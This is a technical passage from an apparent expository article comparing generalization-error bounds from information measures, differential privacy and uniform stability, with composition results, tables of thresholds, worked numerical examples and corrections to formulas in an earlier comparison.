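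If the bounds hold only for the original distribution, their sum need not bound the alpha-mutual information of the pair at any finite order. If the earlier algorithm in the example returns 5,020 bits instead of 20, the later algorithm has less than 0.00001 bits of alpha-mutual information at order 2 for any fixed string, but the pair reveals all 10,000 bits. A rule for a fixed distribution would need a conditional version of I_α, and *On conditional Sibson's α-Mutual Information* (2021) presents several candidates that suit different applications. Which of them would give a practical composition rule remains open.

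More is known when the later algorithm doesn't see W₁. If the two outputs are independent given the sample, Esposito and colleagues prove that

I_α(S, (W₁, W₂)) ≤ ((α − 1/2)/(α − 1)) · (I_2α(S, W₁) + I_2α(S, W₂)).

At α = 2 the factor is 1.5, and as α goes to infinity the leakages simply add. Such sums eventually overstate the total leakage. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) shows that when an algorithm repeatedly publishes results with fresh noise, I_α approaches a finite upper limit, the sample's Rényi entropy of order 1/α.

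**Privacy.** Differential privacy compares fixed samples, so its guarantees for private algorithms run in sequence don't depend on the data distribution. Their values of ε and δ_dp add up, and we can apply the max-information theorem once, to the whole sequence. The difficulty arises when we mix private algorithms with algorithms that are safe for another reason.

An approximately private algorithm can come first in such a mixture, with later algorithms adding their own bounds, but it cannot come second. In the error-correcting-code example of Rogers and colleagues, the private algorithm has at most one bit of approximate max-information on independent fair bits for any fixed code, but at least n − 1 bits after an earlier algorithm has chosen the code. For a sample of a million bits, ε = 0.5 and δ_dp of about 10⁻⁶, the earlier algorithm's output needs only about 19,000 bits.

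A purely private algorithm may come second, but only with the weaker bound nε, which holds for dependent examples.

If the earlier output has only a few bits, a union bound does better than adding values of k. For each of the 2^r possible values of an r-bit output, the later algorithm is private and runs on independent examples, so a guarantee with failure probability δ/2^r for each value suffices. With pure privacy, r = 20, n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the gap rises only from 0.040 to 0.051. With approximate privacy, δ_dp must be below δ/(n · 2^r), here about 10⁻¹⁶. The counterexample violates this condition because its earlier output is far longer than log₂(1/δ_dp) bits.

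Adaptive composition does not preserve uniform stability. For example, a stable algorithm can encode the training set in the far decimal places of its weights, and a later algorithm can decode them and return the memorizer's hypothesis. For any fixed weights, the later algorithm ignores the sample, so it has γ = 0, but the composition has γ = 1. The steps of stochastic gradient descent do compose, because the proof of their stability tracks the distance between two parameter vectors. A small distance limits the effect of every later step, whereas a small change in the loss does not.

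## How the bounds widen as the failure probability shrinks

We can compare the approaches at a given confidence level by setting each bound on the failure probability equal to δ and solving for the threshold η. The table lists the results for losses in [0, 1].

| Condition | Threshold η |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis fixed in advance | √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) |
| Mutual information I | √((I + (1 + δ) log 2)/(2nδ)) |
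| Mutual information and M_m, a moment of log R | √((I + M_m·(2/δ)^(1/m) + log(4/δ))/(2n)) |
| Alpha-mutual information I_α | √((I_α + log 2 + (α/(α − 1)) log(1/δ))/(2n)) |
| Maximal leakage ℒ (or pure max-information in its place) | √((ℒ + log(2/δ))/(2n)) |
| Approximate max-information k at slack β < δ | √((k + log(2/(δ − β)))/(2n)) |
| Pure ε-differential privacy | ε/4 + √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) |
| Approximate privacy, through max-information | as for approximate max-information, with β ≥ nδ_dp |
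| Uniform stability, McDiarmid | γ + (2nγ + 1)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| Uniform stability, 2026 bound | e(33γ log(1/δ) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n)) |

The McDiarmid row covers positive gaps only, and replacing log(1/δ) by log(2/δ) extends it to both signs. The last row needs δ ≤ e⁻².

### Where δ enters

With mutual information, 1/δ multiplies everything under the root, so making failure 100 times rarer makes the threshold about ten times as wide. *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) weakens this dependence by using a central moment of log R as well as its mean. Let M_m be the m-th root of the m-th central moment. By Markov's inequality, log R exceeds I + M_m·(2/δ)^(1/m) with probability at most δ/2, and the strong converse lemma then gives the threshold in the third row. This replaces the factor of 1/δ with its m-th root. Hellström and Durisi caution that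 such a bound is only as good as one's control over the higher moments.

Maximal leakage and pure max-information are added to log(2/δ), so dependence on the data widens the bound less as δ shrinks. Once log(2/δ) is much larger than the leakage ℒ, the threshold exceeds that for a hypothesis fixed in advance by roughly ℒ/(2√(2n log(2/δ))). For alpha-mutual information of finite order α, the factor α/(α − 1) prevents the threshold from approaching the fixed-hypothesis threshold. At α = 2, the ratio of the two tends to √2 as δ shrinks.

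The privacy term ε/4 does not depend on δ. Under approximate privacy, however, the max-information argument gives no threshold when δ ≤ nδ_dp.

The stability term of the 2026 uniform-stability bound grows like log(1/δ), so reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles it. Dewasurendra's lower bound shows that slower growth, such as √log(1/δ), is impossible in general.

### Correcting an earlier comparison

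Esposito and colleagues compare most of these routes by failure probability and sample size, but several of their entries need correction.

For the chi-squared divergence, the paper gives a sample size of (log(1 + χ²) + 2 log(√2/δ))/η². This is twice the correct value, because solving the paper's inequality for n gives a denominator of 2η². With χ² = 1, η = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the correct sample size is 1,451.

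For pure privacy with ε ≤ η/2, they print a failure probability of ¼ exp(−nη²/12). This can't be right. Take one example, a constant hypothesis and a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The algorithm is perfectly private and the absolute gap is always 1/2, yet at η = 0.4 the formula gives about 0.25. The privacy threshold above gives a valid replacement. If ε ≤ η/2, then ε/4 is at most η/8, which leaves at least 7η/8 for the sampling error, and so

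P(|gen(W, S)| > η) ≤ 4 exp(−49nη²/32).

At η = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this requires 993 examples. The printed formula asks for 14,915, despite its impossible prefactor.

The comparison's mutual-information entry is in bits, while the other entries use natural logarithms, and it gives the sample size only to order I/(η²δ). In nats, the full expression is (I + (1 + δ) log 2)/(2η²δ). The leakage entry and the sample size for alpha-mutual information are correct, but the corresponding probability for alpha-mutual information has a misplaced parenthesis.

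For stability, they leave the dependence on γ and η unspecified. When γ = c/n, McDiarmid's inequality requires about (2c + 1)² log(1/δ)/(2η²) examples. No such formula exists for γ = c/√n. Their entry for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d replaces the logarithm of the number of hypotheses with d. This is safe for the class of all labelings of d points, which has 2^d members, but in other finite classes the logarithm can be far larger than d.

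### A private choice among 100 hypotheses

Suppose an algorithm chooses one of 100 hypotheses, satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.02, and trains on n = 10,000 examples. We can bound its generalization error in several ways because it has few possible outputs and is private. The calculations below use a failure probability of δ = 10⁻⁶.

- **Privacy, through max-information:** 0.02/4 + √(15.20/20,000) = 0.0050 + 0.0276 = 0.0326.
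- **Leakage:** counting outputs gives ℒ ≤ log 100 ≈ 4.61, so η = √((4.61 + 14.51)/20,000) = 0.0309. The alternative bound ℒ ≤ nε = 200 is useless here.
- **Alpha-mutual information of order 2:** counting outputs gives √((4.61 + 0.69 + 27.63)/20,000) = 0.0406.
- **Mutual information:** privacy implies I ≤ nε²/8 = 0.5, so η = √((0.5 + 0.69)/0.02) = 7.7.

The gap never exceeds 1, so the last bound is vacuous. The table adds the thresholds at δ = 10⁻² and some variants.

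| Route | What we know | δ = 10⁻² | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis fixed in advance | – | 0.0163 | 0.0269 |
| Maximal leakage | ℒ ≤ log 100 | 0.0223 | 0.0309 |
| Privacy, through max-information | ε = 0.02 | 0.0223 | 0.0326 |
| Alpha-mutual information, α = 2 | I₂ ≤ log 100 | 0.0269 | 0.0406 |
| Alpha-mutual information, α = 2 | I₂ ≤ 1 | 0.0233 | 0.0383 |
| Alpha-mutual information, best α | I_α ≤ α/2 | 0.0210 | 0.0318 |
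| Mutual information | I ≤ 0.5 | 0.0775 | 7.7 |
| Stability of the coin-averaged loss, McDiarmid | γ ≤ 0.01 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

At δ = 10⁻², the leakage and privacy bounds each add 0.0060 to the threshold for a fixed hypothesis. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the leakage bound adds 0.0040 and the privacy bound adds 0.0056. An analyst who needs very high confidence therefore gets a tighter bound here by counting the algorithm's outputs than by using its privacy guarantee. With a million hypotheses, the privacy bound would be tighter, because the leakage threshold would rise to 0.038 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and the privacy threshold would not change.

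Pure privacy limits D_α, and hence I_α, to nαε²/8, and the variants of alpha-mutual information use this limit. Here it equals α/2 nats, which at order 2 is 1 nat, well below log 100. The best order is about 4 at δ = 10⁻² and about 6.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶. At δ = 10⁻², the best order gives the smallest threshold of all the routes.

If we know only that the algorithm is differentially private, more data doesn't make the mutual-information bound useful at small δ. The bound on the mutual information I grows in proportion to n, so the threshold never falls below ε/(4√δ), which is 5, and therefore vacuous, at δ = 10⁻⁶. The sharper inequality of Liu and colleagues lowers the threshold at δ = 10⁻² from 0.0775 to 0.053, but it is also vacuous at δ = 10⁻⁶.

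Higher moments give smaller thresholds. The random parts of the n increments of log R have a combined standard deviation of at most 1, and the sum of their conditional means stays between 0 and 0.5. So M₂ is at most 1.25, which gives a threshold of 0.30 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The fourth moment gives about 0.07 and the eighth about 0.04, which is close to the threshold that differential privacy gives through max-information.

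Uniform stability gives weak bounds here. Privacy makes the loss, averaged over the algorithm's random coins, about 0.01-uniformly stable, so the factor 2nγ + 1 is 201 at n = 10,000. The 2026 bound is no better, at 4.2 and 12.5 for the two confidence levels. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the mean-square bound gives 0.42 at δ = 10⁻². These figures apply only to the generalization gap averaged over the algorithm's coins.

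Now weaken the guarantee to approximate privacy with δ_dp = 10⁻⁹ and keep ε = 0.02. The theorem of Lampert and colleagues, with the best division of δ between the slack and the sampling error, gives these thresholds:

| δ | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.022 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.028 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.032 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.043 |
| 10⁻⁵ or less | none |

The differential-privacy threshold is still only 0.043 when δ is 10% above nδ_dp = 10⁻⁵, the floor at which it ceases to exist. The leakage threshold of 0.0309 at δ = 10⁻⁶ remains valid below that floor because it comes from counting outputs and doesn't rely on privacy.

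### A deterministic learner with γ = 2/n

The regularized learner from the section on upper bounds, with λ = 1, returns a vector in the unit ball and has γ ≤ 2/n. It is not differentially private, and on continuous data its leakage and approximate max-information are generally infinite, so the bound has to come from uniform stability. Taking γ = 2/n with n = 10,000 gives γ = 0.0002 and 2nγ + 1 = 5.

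| δ | McDiarmid | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.076 | 0.165 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.132 | 0.391 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.186 | 0.698 |

At δ = 10⁻⁶ the calculations are

0.0002 + 5 · √(13.82/20,000) = 0.132

and

e(33 · 0.0002 · 13.82 + √(27.63/10,000)) = e(0.0912 + 0.0526) = 0.391.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen state their bound with log(e²/δ), which would give 0.44, but for δ this small their moment inequality allows log(1/δ). The older bound is tighter in both cases. Even a smaller γ would not change this, because the sampling term of the 2026 bound alone is 0.143, more than the entire McDiarmid threshold.

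The 2026 bound should do better for less stable learners. Let γ = 2/√n and keep δ = 10⁻⁶. McDiarmid's threshold is then

10.5 + 4.6/√n,

which never falls below 1. The 2026 threshold is about 2,493/√n. The two cross near n = 56,000, where both are about 10.5, so the reversal has no practical meaning. The newer bound first drops below 1 at about 6.2 million examples, and it needs about 620 million to reach 0.1. At δ = 10⁻² the crossing comes near n = 19,000, again with both thresholds far above 1, and the newer bound becomes nonvacuous at about 700,000 examples.

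The newer theorem is useful in a range between these two cases. With a million examples and δ = 10⁻⁶, the 2026 threshold is smaller than the one from McDiarmid's inequality whenever γ exceeds about 3/n. For instance, at γ = 10⁻⁴ McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.53 and the 2026 bound gives 0.14.

The information routes can still bound the deterministic learner's gap if we first round its output. We cover the unit ball with a fixed grid of points so that every vector is within 0.005 of a grid point, which takes at most 401^d points in d dimensions. Replacing W by its nearest grid point changes each loss by at most 0.005, and so the gap by at most 0.01. The rounded output has leakage at most 6.0·d nats. In 10 dimensions, with n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the leakage bound for the rounded vector is 0.061, so the original gap is at most 0.071, which is smaller than both stability bounds. In 100 dimensions,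 the bound on the original gap is 0.185, and McDiarmid's inequality again gives a smaller one because γ does not depend on the dimension.

### The rare leaker under each measure

The rare leaker has a gap of 1 in a fraction p of its runs and returns a fixed hypothesis in the rest. No correct single-draw bound can therefore give a threshold below 1 when δ < p. The table uses p = 0.01, n = 10,000 and examples with 10⁹ equally likely values. The last column gives bounds on the probability of a gap above 1/2, whose true value is 0.01.

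| Measure | Value for the leaker | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2,072 nats | 0.41 |
| Alpha-mutual information, finite order | 207,223 nats at α = 2 | at least 0.99 at every order |
| Maximal leakage | 207,228 nats | none |
| Pure max-information | 207,233 nats | none |
| Approximate max-information, β = 0.01 | 0 nats | 0.01 |
| Approximate privacy, through max-information | ε = 0, δ_dp = 0.01 | none |
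| Stability of the coin-averaged loss | γ = 0.01 | none for a single run |
| Stability with the coins fixed | γ = 0 for 99% of coin settings | 0.01 |

Collecting more data doesn't tighten the leakage bound or the mutual-information bound. The leakage is close to n times the logarithm of the number of possible examples, so n cancels under the root and the threshold stays near √(log(10⁹)/2) ≈ 3.2. For mutual information, the leak probability multiplies the term under the root, and the threshold is about √(0.104/δ), which is below 1 only when δ exceeds 0.104, about ten times the actual leak probability.

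With approximate max-information, a slack of β = p accounts for every leak, and for any δ above p the threshold is

√(log(2/(δ − p))/(2n)).

This is only 0.020 at δ = 0.011 and 0.017 at δ = 0.015. The usual choice β = δ/2 gives no useful threshold at δ = 0.015 because it is too small to cover the leaks.

Someone who knows only the leaker's privacy parameters has to allow for much more frequent failures. The leaker is (0, p)-differentially private, so the max-information theorem gives k = 0 with a slack of np. In the table's example the slack is 100, which makes the bound vacuous because probabilities never exceed 1. If p is instead 10⁻⁸, the theorem gives a threshold of 0.022 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ but none at δ = 10⁻⁴, although the leaker actually fails once in 100 million runs. Because δ has to exceed the slack np, adding examples raises the smallest failure probability the theorem can guarantee.

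The direct monitor theorem avoids the factor n. Every (0, p)-private algorithm is also (0.041, p)-private, and with ε = 0.041 the theorem shows that the absolute gap is below 0.74 except with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. This probability is about 24 times the true failure probability, and few users would find a threshold of 0.74 informative.

The stability guarantee depends on whether we average over the algorithm's coins or fix them first. If we average, the leaker's loss changes by at most p when one example changes, so γ = p. The bound |E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ γ then holds with equality because the expected gap is p, but it does not bound the gap in a single run. If we fix the coins first, the algorithm is constant for a fraction 1 − p of the coin settings, and for these McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. Adding p to the failure probability for the remaining settings gives the same threshold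 as approximate max-information.
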